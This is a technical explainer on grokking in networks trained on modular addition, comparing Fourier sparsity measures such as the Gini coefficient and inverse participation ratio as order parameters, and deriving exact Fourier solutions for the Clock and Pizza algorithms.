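# Fourier sparsity as an order parameter when networks learn modular addition by different algorithms

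## Modular addition, grokking and the idea of an order parameter

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. To compute (a + b) mod p, one adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by p, so 3 + 4 gives 2 when p = 5. Clocks work the same way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Modular addition is a standard task for studying how neural networks learn, because the correct rule is simple and all the possible sums fit in a small table. Networks that learn it tend to have weights shaped like a few waves, and they can combine those waves into an answer in more than one way.

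### The task and the networks

Mathematicians call the numbers 0 to p − 1 residues. There are p² ordered pairs of them, and so p² questions. Researchers usually pick a random part of the table as training data and keep the remaining pairs for testing. Here is the table for p = 5 with fifteen answers shown and ten held back:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | ? | 3 | 4 |
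| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to a Sudoku. It is harder than it looks because the network receives each number as an abstract symbol, with no indication that 3 comes after 2. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts two ways of getting every training pair right. A lookup table stores the fifteen training answers and can't usefully answer 2 + 4, which isn't among them, whereas a network that has found the rule answers 1. Both have perfect training accuracy, so test accuracy is needed to distinguish them. The test pairs come from the same table, so a change of subject matter can't explain a failure.

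Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained the simpler of the two networks that recur in this research. Each of the two input numbers is one-hot encoded as p entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The 2p entries feed a single hidden layer, where each neuron adds its weights for the two entries equal to 1, squares the sum and passes the result to p outputs. Each output is a logit, the network's score for one candidate answer, and the highest score is the prediction.

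The other network is a one-layer transformer. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version that first replaces each input with a learned list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings of a and b at the position where the answer will appear, and a layer of 512 neurons helps turn the mixture into logits. The proportions of the mixture depend on the inputs, so the network can use attention to multiply something derived from a by something derived from b.

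Both networks contain lists with one entry per residue. The weights from the first input's p switches to a given neuron form such a list, as do the values of each of the 128 embedding coordinates across all p numbers.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a close relative of modular addition. Within 1,000 optimisation steps it answered nearly all its training pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the test pairs barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They named this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113. It fitted those pairs early and generalised after around 10,000 passes through them.

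The delay depends heavily on how much data the network gets. Power and colleagues found that in another task, combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50% when the training set was already near the smallest workable size. Training and test accuracy rise more or less together when data is plentiful, but Gromov reports that the one-hidden-layer network never generalises if it has too little. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, shortens the delay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their transformers without weight decay or similar regularisation, but Gromov observed it with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, so grokking does not always require weight decay.

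The choice of training pairs also matters. In the small table above, six of the ten blanks have the same sum filled in with the numbers swapped. For example, 2 + 4 is missing, but 4 + 2 is there. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 97 with (a, b) and (b, a) always either both in the training set or both in the test set. They did not change the model, the optimiser or the size of the training set. Test accuracy stayed low across ten runs with different seeds and splits.

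People compare grokking to phase transitions such as freezing and boiling because test accuracy stays low for a long time, then rises steeply, and does so only if there is enough training data. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on finding an order parameter, a quantity measured inside the network that tracks the transition. The most popular candidate comes from Fourier analysis.

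### Waves over the residues

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves, which can give a short description of a list that looks like noise. A wave of frequency k has the form A cos(2πkx/p + φ), where x runs over the residues. It completes k cycles between x = 0 and x = p, the amplitude A is its height, and the phase φ is the point in its cycle at which it starts.

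Two sums measure how much of frequency k a list f contains. C is the sum of f(x) cos(2πkx/p) over all entries, and S is the same sum with sine in place of cosine. Waves of other frequencies cancel in these sums, so C and S depend only on the wave of frequency k in f. The amplitude of that wave is (2/p)√(C² + S²), and the signs and ratio of C and S determine its phase. C² + S² is the power at frequency k, and the powers at all frequencies make up the Fourier spectrum of the list.

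At whole-number values of x, a cosine of frequency p − k has the same values as one of frequency k. An odd p therefore has only (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies besides the constant term, which is two for p = 5 and 56 for p = 113. Each frequency has an amplitude and a phase, so together with the constant they make p numbers, as many as in the original list, and the transform loses no information.

A pure wave has all its power at one frequency. At the other extreme, a list with a 1 at a single residue and 0 everywhere else has the same power at every frequency, so a neuron that responded to only one value of a would have a flat spectrum.

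Waves suit modular addition because angles repeat after a full turn, just as residues mod p repeat after p steps. Each residue x can be placed on a circle at the angle 2πkx/p. With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. Those angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2, and 3 + 4 = 2 mod 5. k = 2 also works, with steps of 144° and the residues in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 around the circle. In Zhao's algebraic version, shifting a wave in complex form by b multiplies it by a fixed number of size one, which changes its phase but not its amplitude. The same operation therefore works for all p² cells of the table.

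This is an argument that a compact solution exists, not that training will find it. In practice, it often does. The trained transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on five of its 56 frequencies, which they called key frequencies. Gromov also found waves in the one-hidden-layer network, and observed that they are absent when the network first fits its training data and form later, as test accuracy climbs.

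The spectrum starts out spread over many frequencies and becomes concentrated on a few at roughly the time the network groks. A measure of this concentration, or Fourier sparsity, therefore looks like a good way to track grokking inside the network. But mild concentration is weak evidence that a network has generalised. In the mirrored-split runs of Tian and colleagues, some frequencies stood out even though the network never generalised, although they did so much less than in a network that had grokked.

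### Order parameters

Physicists describe a phase change with two kinds of quantity. A control parameter is an external condition that can be varied, such as temperature. An order parameter is a measured quantity whose value indicates which phase the system is in. In an idealised block of iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' small magnets point the same way.

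The same block shows both main types of transition. If we heat it with no external magnetic field, its magnetisation shrinks steadily to zero at a definite temperature, which is a continuous transition. If we instead keep the block cold and reverse an external field, its equilibrium magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other without passing through the values in between. This jump is a first-order transition, and the two states can coexist at the transition point.

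Zhao defines an order parameter for a network as a single number that is near 0 while the network memorises and near 1 once it has the structured rule. Zhao also argues that this number should not be test accuracy, because it is meant to explain why test accuracy rises. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the top score. The probability of the right answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test pair without changing accuracy, if some wrong answer stayed slightly ahead, and a small further gain would then look like a leap. In a related argument, Nanda and colleagues divide their transformer's training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and find that the wave-based mechanism grows gradually during circuit formation. Test accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers.

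A steep curve is also weak evidence because only an infinitely large system has a truly sharp transition. In a finite system the change is more gradual, so one has to check whether it sharpens as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, did this with p as the system size and the training fraction, the share of the table used for training, as the control parameter. They trained two-layer transformers on 13 primes and 10 training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination. Their order parameter compares the variance of the network's internal activations along the five strongest directions with the variance along all the others. The change sharpened with p, and a statistic designed to locate a common transition point gave a training fraction of about 0.39, or 0.42 in a denser follow-up with primes up to 397. The peak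 in run-to-run fluctuations kept growing with p, whereas it would have levelled off if the change were merely smooth. The evidence on the type of transition conflicts. One indicator shifted towards first-order at the two largest primes, but the runs did not split into the two separate groups one would expect from coexisting phases.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, reached a firmer answer by calculation. They took Gromov's type of network, added noise to its training and let it settle into equilibrium. Their order parameter is the strength of a given wave in a neuron's input weights. As the noise falls, a second stable state appears with that strength well above zero. Over a range of noise levels the two states coexist, with some neurons carrying waves while others stay near zero, like droplets forming in vapour. To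 get an exact result, they departed from the experimental setup in two ways. They treated the full table as training data, which removes the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking, and they used a specially chosen form of weight decay to keep the frequencies separate.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies addition modulo 97 and uses the sum of all squared weights as the order parameter, with weight decay playing the role of the external magnetic field. Unlike magnetisation, this sum never falls to zero in either phase. It also ignores the structure of the weights, including their Fourier components. Bi and colleagues deliberately avoided Fourier measures because these assume in advance which basis matters. That assumption is well founded for modular addition, and a Fourier measure provides information about the mechanism that a total norm cannot.

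### Two transitions with one name

These studies all concern the transition from memorising to generalising. Most descriptions of grokking follow a single network over training time, which is not quite a control parameter because nobody holds it fixed while the network settles. Bi and colleagues, like Rubin and colleagues, instead vary the data or the noise and compare networks at the end of training. In both approaches, the network generalises to unseen pairs on only one side of the transition.

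In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the term "phase transition" differently, for a change in the algorithm used by networks that generalise on both sides of the transition, and called such a transition representational. They trained many transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied the attention rate, a setting from 0 to 1 that mixes constant attention, which is the same for every input, with ordinary learned attention. They compared only runs with perfect test accuracy, so accuracy cannot serve as an order parameter for this transition.

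At high attention rates, the networks mostly learned an algorithm known as Clock. It treats the two inputs as rotations, carries out one after the other and reads the answer from the final angle. This requires multiplying quantities derived from the two inputs, which learned attention makes possible.

At low attention rates, most of the networks with circular embeddings used Pizza. This algorithm takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle and reads the answer from the slice of the disc where that midpoint falls. Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, but it works poorly when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint then lands near the centre, where all the slices meet.

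Zhong and colleagues distinguished Pizza from Clock with two measures, based on the logits and their gradients, that don't count frequencies. Researchers have mostly used Fourier sparsity to track grokking. For a single Fourier measure to locate both transitions, it would have to change when a network stops memorising and change again, recognisably, when the algorithm changes from Pizza to Clock. It may not detect the second transition, because both algorithms start from the same circles and we would expect either to produce a spectrum concentrated on a few frequencies.

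## Measures of Fourier sparsity and how they are computed

A sparsity measure reduces a Fourier spectrum to one number. Five measures are common in work on modular addition, and different measures can rank the same two spectra in opposite orders. The same measure can also give different values for the same network, depending on conventions that papers often don't state.

All five start from the n = (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies other than the constant term. If P_k is the power at frequency k, its share of the total is

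q_k = P_k / (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n),

and the shares add up to 1.

### Counts and top shares

The key-frequency count is the number of frequencies whose power exceeds some threshold. Nanda and colleagues picked five key frequencies by inspection, without a numerical cut-off, which was safe because a wide gap in power separated them from the rest. When they rebuilt the network's map from hidden neurons to logits using only those five frequencies, the error was under 0.55% of the map's size. Earlier in training there may be no such gap, and the count then needs an explicit rule.

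*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) defines a sparsity measure called Fourier Frequency Density. It measures the cosine and sine parts of a weight matrix separately at each frequency, counts the cosine parts that exceed half the largest cosine part, does the same for the sines, and divides the combined count by the total number of parts. With p = 97 there are 96 parts, so five equally strong frequencies give 10/96, or about 0.10. Lower values mean a sparser spectrum, unlike the Gini coefficient and the IPR, which increase with sparsity.

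Any cut-off creates artificial jumps in the count. If the cut-off is 50% of the largest, a frequency that falls from 51% to 49% is no longer counted, although the weights have barely changed. This is a serious defect in an order parameter, because a jump is supposed to indicate a first-order transition.

The top-m share avoids the cut-off by adding up the m largest shares. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses m = 5 and reports 98.5% for a transformer's embedding, against about 75% for two networks without attention. The measure still requires a choice of m, and it gives every spectrum with m or fewer frequencies the same score. With m = 5, a network that uses one frequency and a network that uses five equally both score 100%.

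### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* explains it with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income earned by the poorest 20% of people, the poorest 40% and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

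For a spectrum, frequencies take the place of people and power takes the place of income. An equivalent formula compares every frequency with every other:

G = (sum over all i and j of |q_i − q_j|) / 2n.

If m frequencies share the power equally and the rest have none, G = 1 − m/n. The maximum is therefore 1 − 1/n rather than 1. With p = 113, one frequency gives 0.98 and five give 0.91, so quite different solutions have similar values near the maximum.

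In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which Nanda and colleagues cite, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six properties they thought any such measure should have. Only the Gini coefficient had all six. The "Robin Hood" property is that moving power from a strong frequency to a weak one should lower the measure. The "Cloning" and "Babies" properties matter more here. Cloning means that duplicating every entry in the list should not change the measure, and Babies means that adding entries with no power should raise it.

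"Babies" is a sensible property if sparsity means using a small part of what is available, but it is unhelpful for comparing how many frequencies networks trained with different p use. Five equally strong frequencies have a Gini coefficient of 0 when p = 11, because there are only five, and 0.91 when p = 113.

### The inverse participation ratio

Gromov took the inverse participation ratio, or IPR, from the physics of localised waves. An electron in a solid behaves as a wave, and in a regular crystal that wave can extend through the whole material. P. W. Anderson proposed that enough disorder, such as impurities, would trap the wave in one region. The IPR distinguishes the two cases by summing the squared probabilities of finding the electron at each site. It is 1 if the electron sits on a single site and 1/N if it is spread evenly over N sites. The measure is called "participation" because,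 when it is applied to vibrations, its inverse is roughly the number of atoms that take part.

In a network, frequencies replace sites, so a neuron whose weights form a pure wave counts as localised.

Gromov first scales a neuron's Fourier-transformed weights so that their squares add up to 1. Calling the scaled weights w_ν, the definition is

IPR_r = sum over ν of |w_ν|^(2r).

With r = 1 the IPR is always 1. The usual choice is r = 2. Since |w_ν|² is a share of the power, the IPR is then the sum of the squared shares, q_1² + q_2² + … + q_n². This is also the probability that two units of power drawn at random come from the same frequency. When m frequencies share the power equally, the IPR is 1/m for any p.

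The participation ratio, 1/IPR, measures the effective number of frequencies. It equals m when m frequencies are equally strong, and can fall between whole numbers when their strengths differ. The mean participation ratio across neurons generally differs from the inverse of their mean IPR. For example, two neurons with participation ratios of 1 and 5 have a mean participation ratio of 3, but their mean IPR is 0.6, which inverts to 1.67.

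### An example with p = 11

With p = 11 there are five frequencies. The count below uses a cut-off of half the largest amplitude, which is equivalent to a quarter of the largest power.

| Shares of power | Count | Top-2 share | Gini | IPR | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
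| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 |

The second and third rows have the same Gini coefficient, although one describes two clean waves and the other a single wave with noise at every other frequency. If we lower the leading share in the third row from 0.8 to 0.75 and divide the rest equally among the other frequencies, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.55 and the IPR to 0.58. The noisy single wave is then less sparse than the two clean waves by the Gini coefficient but more sparse by the IPR. This is because squaring makes small shares contribute almost nothing to the IPR, while they still lower the Gini coefficient. The difference matters for trained networks with some leftover noise.

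### Neurons and layers

So far each spectrum has come from a single list of weights, but a layer has hundreds of lists. Neuron-level sparsity is the average sparsity of the individual neurons' spectra. Layer-level sparsity is the sparsity of the single spectrum produced by adding up the neurons' power at each frequency.

The same layer can have the highest possible sparsity by mean neuron-level IPR and the lowest possible by the Gini coefficient of its summed spectrum. Suppose p = 11 and a layer has five equally strong neurons, each with a different single frequency. Every neuron has an IPR of 1, so the mean is also 1. The summed spectrum is flat, so the layer's Gini coefficient is 0.

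In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo p = 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven frequencies.

A layer's IPR or Gini coefficient never exceeds the power-weighted mean over its neurons, because the layer's shares are an average of its neurons' shares, weighted by each neuron's power, and averaging can only even out a spectrum. Gromov uses an unweighted mean, which gives a nearly dead neuron as much influence as a strong one, so many weak, noisy neurons can lower the mean without affecting the output much.

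Neuron-level sparsity shows whether each neuron's activation has become a sinusoidal function of the inputs, while layer-level sparsity depends on how many different frequencies the network uses. A change of algorithm could alter one without the other, so a candidate order parameter has to specify whether it measures sparsity per neuron or across the layer.

### Conventions that change the number

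A standard Fourier transform has separate entries for frequencies k and p − k (also written −k), and a real cosine's power is split equally between them. A pure cosine therefore has an IPR of 1/2 if we keep the two entries separate and 1 if we merge them. The Gini coefficient is the same in both cases, because listing every frequency twice is the "Cloning" operation, which leaves it unchanged.

Papers differ on whether to merge a cosine's two Fourier entries, sometimes within one research group. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the IPR a range of 1/p to 1, which implies p separate entries. Under that convention, a pure cosine has an IPR of only 1/2. The same group's follow-up, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), gives the same formula but assigns the exact cosine solution an IPR of 1, which requires merging the two entries.

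Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, found average IPRs near 1/2 and attributed them to single-frequency neurons whose sine and cosine parts count separately. The single-frequency conclusion is reasonable, but the explanation isn't quite right, because splitting a wave with phase φ into sine and cosine parts gives an IPR of cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which ranges from 1/2 to 1 and averages 3/4 over random phases. Counting k and −k separately gives 1/2 at every phase and fits their averages better. Because papers count components differently, an IPR of 0.5 can mean one frequency in one paper and two in another.

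If the transform keeps all p entries, it includes the constant term. A neuron with the same weight for every residue then has an IPR of 1, although it contains no wave.

Sparsity measures also depend on whether they are computed from amplitude or power. Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient from amplitudes, which are square roots of power and therefore less unequal. In the third row of the table above, the leading frequency has 16 times the power of each of the others but only 4 times the amplitude, so the Gini coefficient is 0.6 for power and 0.3 for amplitude. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, apply the usual IPR formula for amplitudes to powers, which makes the spectrum look sparser. For the same row, this gives 0.97 instead of 0.65.

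Measured sparsity also depends on what is transformed. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the embedding, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The logits depend on both inputs, a and b, so they need a two-dimensional transform. In that transform, the same five frequencies appear as twenty components, because each frequency contributes four products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b.

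Activations can look less sparse than the weights that produce them. For example, a neuron might add two pure waves of the same frequency, one for each input, and square the sum. Gromov expands this square into a constant and four waves. The waves in 2a and 2b each have amplitude 1/2, and those in a + b and a − b each have amplitude 1, so their shares of the four waves' total power are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Both lists of weights have an IPR of 1 after merging, but the activation table has an IPR of 0.34.

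A neuron has p input weights for each of the two inputs, and these two lists can be transformed separately or as one. Doshi and colleagues transform them separately, do the same with the neuron's p output weights, and average the three IPRs. Gromov's formula runs over all 2p input weights. If we transform those as one joined list, the IPR also depends on the input phases. Two equally strong waves of the same frequency give an IPR of 1 when their phases are equal, but only about 1/3 when they are half a cycle apart, because the wave breaks where the lists meet and its power leaks into neighbouring frequencies. A drop in the joined IPR could therefore reflect a change of phase with no change in the frequencies used.

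Zhang and colleagues apply a two-dimensional transform to a whole embedding matrix, whose rows are tokens and whose columns are embedding coordinates. The order of the coordinates is arbitrary, so reordering them consistently throughout the network would change the spectrum but not the network's behaviour. The matrix also has 99 rows, because two tokens that aren't numbers are included with the 97 residues. Waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the residues don't do so over all 99 rows, which causes further leakage.

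| Work | Measure | What it transforms | Treatment of k and −k | Quantity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Count by inspection; Gini | Embedding; neuron-to-logit map | Merged | Amplitude | Layer |
| Furuta and colleagues | Density of parts above half the largest | Embedding; neuron-to-logit map | Positive k only; sine and cosine separate | Amplitude | Layer |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Top-5 share | Embedding | Not specified | Power | Layer |
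| Gromov | IPR | Input weights | Formula sums all 2p entries | Power | Neuron |
| Doshi and colleagues | IPR | Input and output weights | Separate, from the stated range | Power | Neuron |
| *Grokking Modular Polynomials* | IPR | Input and output weights | Merged, from the stated value of 1 | Power | Neuron |
| Manning-Coe and colleagues | IPR | Input and output weights | Separate | Power | Neuron |
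| He and colleagues | IPR | Input and output weights | Merged in the theory; not specified for the IPR | Power | Neuron |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gini; IPR | Whole embedding matrix, in two dimensions | Separate | Power for Gini; squared power for IPR | Whole matrix |

### The baseline for random weights

In random weights, some frequencies are stronger than others by chance, so an untrained neuron already appears somewhat sparse. For independent Gaussian weights, with k and −k merged into n frequencies, the average IPR is 2/(n + 1) and the average Gini coefficient of the power is (n − 1)/2n. With p = 113, these are 0.035 and 0.49. With p = 11, they are 0.33 and 0.4, so the average IPR is already a third of its maximum before training starts. This matters in practice because one of the experiments in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses p = 11.

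Pooling greatly lowers the sparsity expected by chance. In an untrained embedding with 128 coordinates, the Gini coefficient averages 0.49 for individual coordinates but is only about 0.05 for the summed power, because chance peaks in different coordinates fall at different frequencies and largely even out. With p = 97, the top-5 share likewise falls from an average of about 33% for a single random list to a little over 10% for a large pooled layer. A Gini coefficient of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of structure in a pooled embedding but no evidence of it in a single neuron.

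Zhang and colleagues report a Gini coefficient near zero for random Gaussian weights. Their printed formula involves no pooling and should give about 0.5, so the plotted values may come from a different calculation. In a more informative control, they shuffled the entries of a trained embedding matrix, and the Gini coefficient fell to the random baseline. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but not their values, so the high coefficient before shuffling must have come from waves across the matrix rather than from a few unusually large weights.

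## Exact Fourier solutions for Clock-like and Pizza-like networks

Modular addition is simple enough that one can write the weights of a working network by hand. Gromov did this for a one-hidden-layer network whose neurons square their input. Each weight vector in that solution is a single cosine, so we know its Fourier sparsity exactly. A few lines of algebra give the logits from these weights, and a similar derivation works for Clock and Pizza. We can then calculate the value a Fourier measure should take for each algorithm.

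### Gromov's solution for squaring neurons

Give a neuron one frequency k and let w = 2πk/p. Its weight for the first input is cos(wa + φ1), its weight for the second is cos(wb + φ2), and its weight to the logit of candidate answer c is cos(wc + φ3). The three phases differ from neuron to neuron. With the phases included, the neuron's activation for inputs a and b is

(cos(wa + φ1) + cos(wb + φ2))² = 1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ1) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ2) + cos(w(a + b) + φ1 + φ2) + cos(w(a − b) + φ1 − φ2).

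The last two terms come from the product of the two cosines. The neuron only adds weights, but squaring the total multiplies one input's wave by the other's, which creates a wave in a + b. An activation function with no squared part can't do this so easily. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared several activation functions on addition modulo 113, with some training labels randomised. Networks generalised well with squaring and with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. With a linear function, they could hardly fit the training data. Test accuracy was very low with tanh, an S-shaped function whose power series contains only odd powers.

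The output weight multiplies all five terms by cos(wc + φ3). Since cos X cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y), the product is a sum of nine waves. Gromov's solution also requires φ1 + φ2 = φ3, which gives the phases in the third column. The last column is for a special case discussed below.

| Wave in | Amplitude | Phase when φ3 = φ1 + φ2 | Phase when also φ1 = φ2 = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
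| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ1 − φ2 | 0 |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ2 − φ1 | 0 |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ1 | 2φ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ2 | −2φ |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ1 + 2φ2 | 4φ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ1 + φ2 | 4φ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ1 + 3φ2 | 4φ |
| c | 1 | φ1 + φ2 | 2φ |

(Gromov's printed expansion has slips in the 2b and c terms, which the table corrects.)

The wave in a + b − c has phase 0 in every neuron. At the right answer it equals ½ in each neuron, so the waves from N neurons interfere constructively and sum to N/2. The phases of the other eight waves vary between neurons. If φ1 and φ2 are independent and uniformly random, these waves mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √N. With 1,000 neurons, the signal at the right answer is 500 and the noise is typically a little over 30.

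The solution uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. If s = a + b − c, the sum of cos(2πks/p) over these frequencies k is (p − 1)/2 at the right answer, where s = 0, and −½ for every other s. All the wrong answers therefore get the same low score, apart from noise.

Random phases cancel better as the network gets wider, so this solution becomes more accurate. Gromov found that trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel more completely. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends the solution to sums of S numbers by raising each neuron's input to the power S instead of squaring it. The expansion then has many more unwanted terms, and the width needed grows exponentially with S.

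With well-chosen phases, the cancellation can be exact with only six neurons of the same frequency. Their φ1 values are 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, with φ2 = 4φ1 and φ3 = 5φ1. Each of the eight unwanted phases changes by a fixed angle from one neuron to the next, and the six waves for each one add up to zero, leaving exactly 3 cos(w(a + b − c)).

The phase condition also appears in networks that were not built to satisfy it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, restate a theorem by Morwani and colleagues: if a squaring network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons has the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers over the whole table, all its neurons are single cosines that satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3. In Gromov's trained networks, φ1 + φ2 − φ3 was also strongly concentrated around zero, more so with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

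### The Clock and Pizza logits

On the circle that both algorithms start from, a is the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b is (cos wb, sin wb). Clock adds the two angles using the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Each term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which is why Clock needs multiplication. To score candidate c, the network takes the dot product of the resulting point with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives

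Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock logit equals 1 at the right answer for every pair of inputs. Up to a constant factor, it is also the term that remains in Gromov's solution. A network with squared activations and independent phases therefore produces Clock logits without attention.

Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

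The direction of the midpoint depends on half the angle that Clock uses, and the factor in front can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the circle. For example, with p = 5 and k = 1, the pairs (0, 2) and (3, 4) both sum to 2 mod 5, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the centre, at 72° and 252°. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because 144° and 504° are both the direction of the number 2.

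A ReLU layer can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. Two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs give one absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Let t = w(a + b)/2, and let r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| be the midpoint's distance from the centre. The absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate minus that of its second is

r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t = r cos(w(a + b)).

The approximation is good. Both |cos t| − |sin t| and cos 2t are 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. Repeating the calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives approximately r sin(w(a + b)). The dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) is then

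Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This derivation, from Zhong and colleagues, needs four absolute values, or eight ReLU neurons, per frequency. They also show that the extra factor isn't specific to this arrangement, because any linear combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that stays the same when a and b are swapped contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). A neuron that receives such a combination gets almost no input when this factor is close to zero.

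### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Trained networks tend to use many neurons at many different angles instead of eight at convenient ones. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how such a layer doubles the angle. They studied a one-layer transformer with constant attention, 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59, which used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most neurons had one dominant frequency, and their output phase was almost exactly twice their input phase φ. Apart from a constant, such a neuron adds the following to the logit of c:

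ReLU(cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ).

The phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where φ is the horizontal axis and each neuron is one rectangle. If we set aside the factor in a − b, the exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

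with φ running from −π to π. To see why, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which expands into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry. The rest is cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the half-turn where cos θ is positive, and that integral is 2/3.

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) rescales every rectangle by the same amount. A negative factor also reverses the sign inside the ReLU, which has the same effect as moving φ by half a turn. This leaves the output weight unchanged because it depends on 2φ. The area therefore depends only on the factor's absolute value, which gives the Pizza formula.

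For the four frequencies, the network's sums differed from the exact integrals by 3 to 5% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues also derived a guaranteed bound on this error from the weights alone. The bound was much looser, at 48 to 70%, but still below the 100% error from estimating the integral as zero. They then trained 150 more networks. Across the whole set, 100 networks had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. The integration errors were below 10% for 82% of the 358 frequencies in those 100 networks.

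The angle doubling comes from the absolute value term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, because the linear part of a single-frequency neuron integrates to zero. He and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the activation function in their trained ReLU network for p = 23, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x and x³, which is chance level for 23 answers.

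### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The extra factor makes Pizza's signal very weak when the two inputs are nearly opposite. With p = 59 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6.1° apart, so 0 and 29 are about 177° apart. Their factor is |cos(29π/59)| ≈ 0.027, so at this frequency Pizza keeps only about 2.7% of the signal it would have for two equal inputs.

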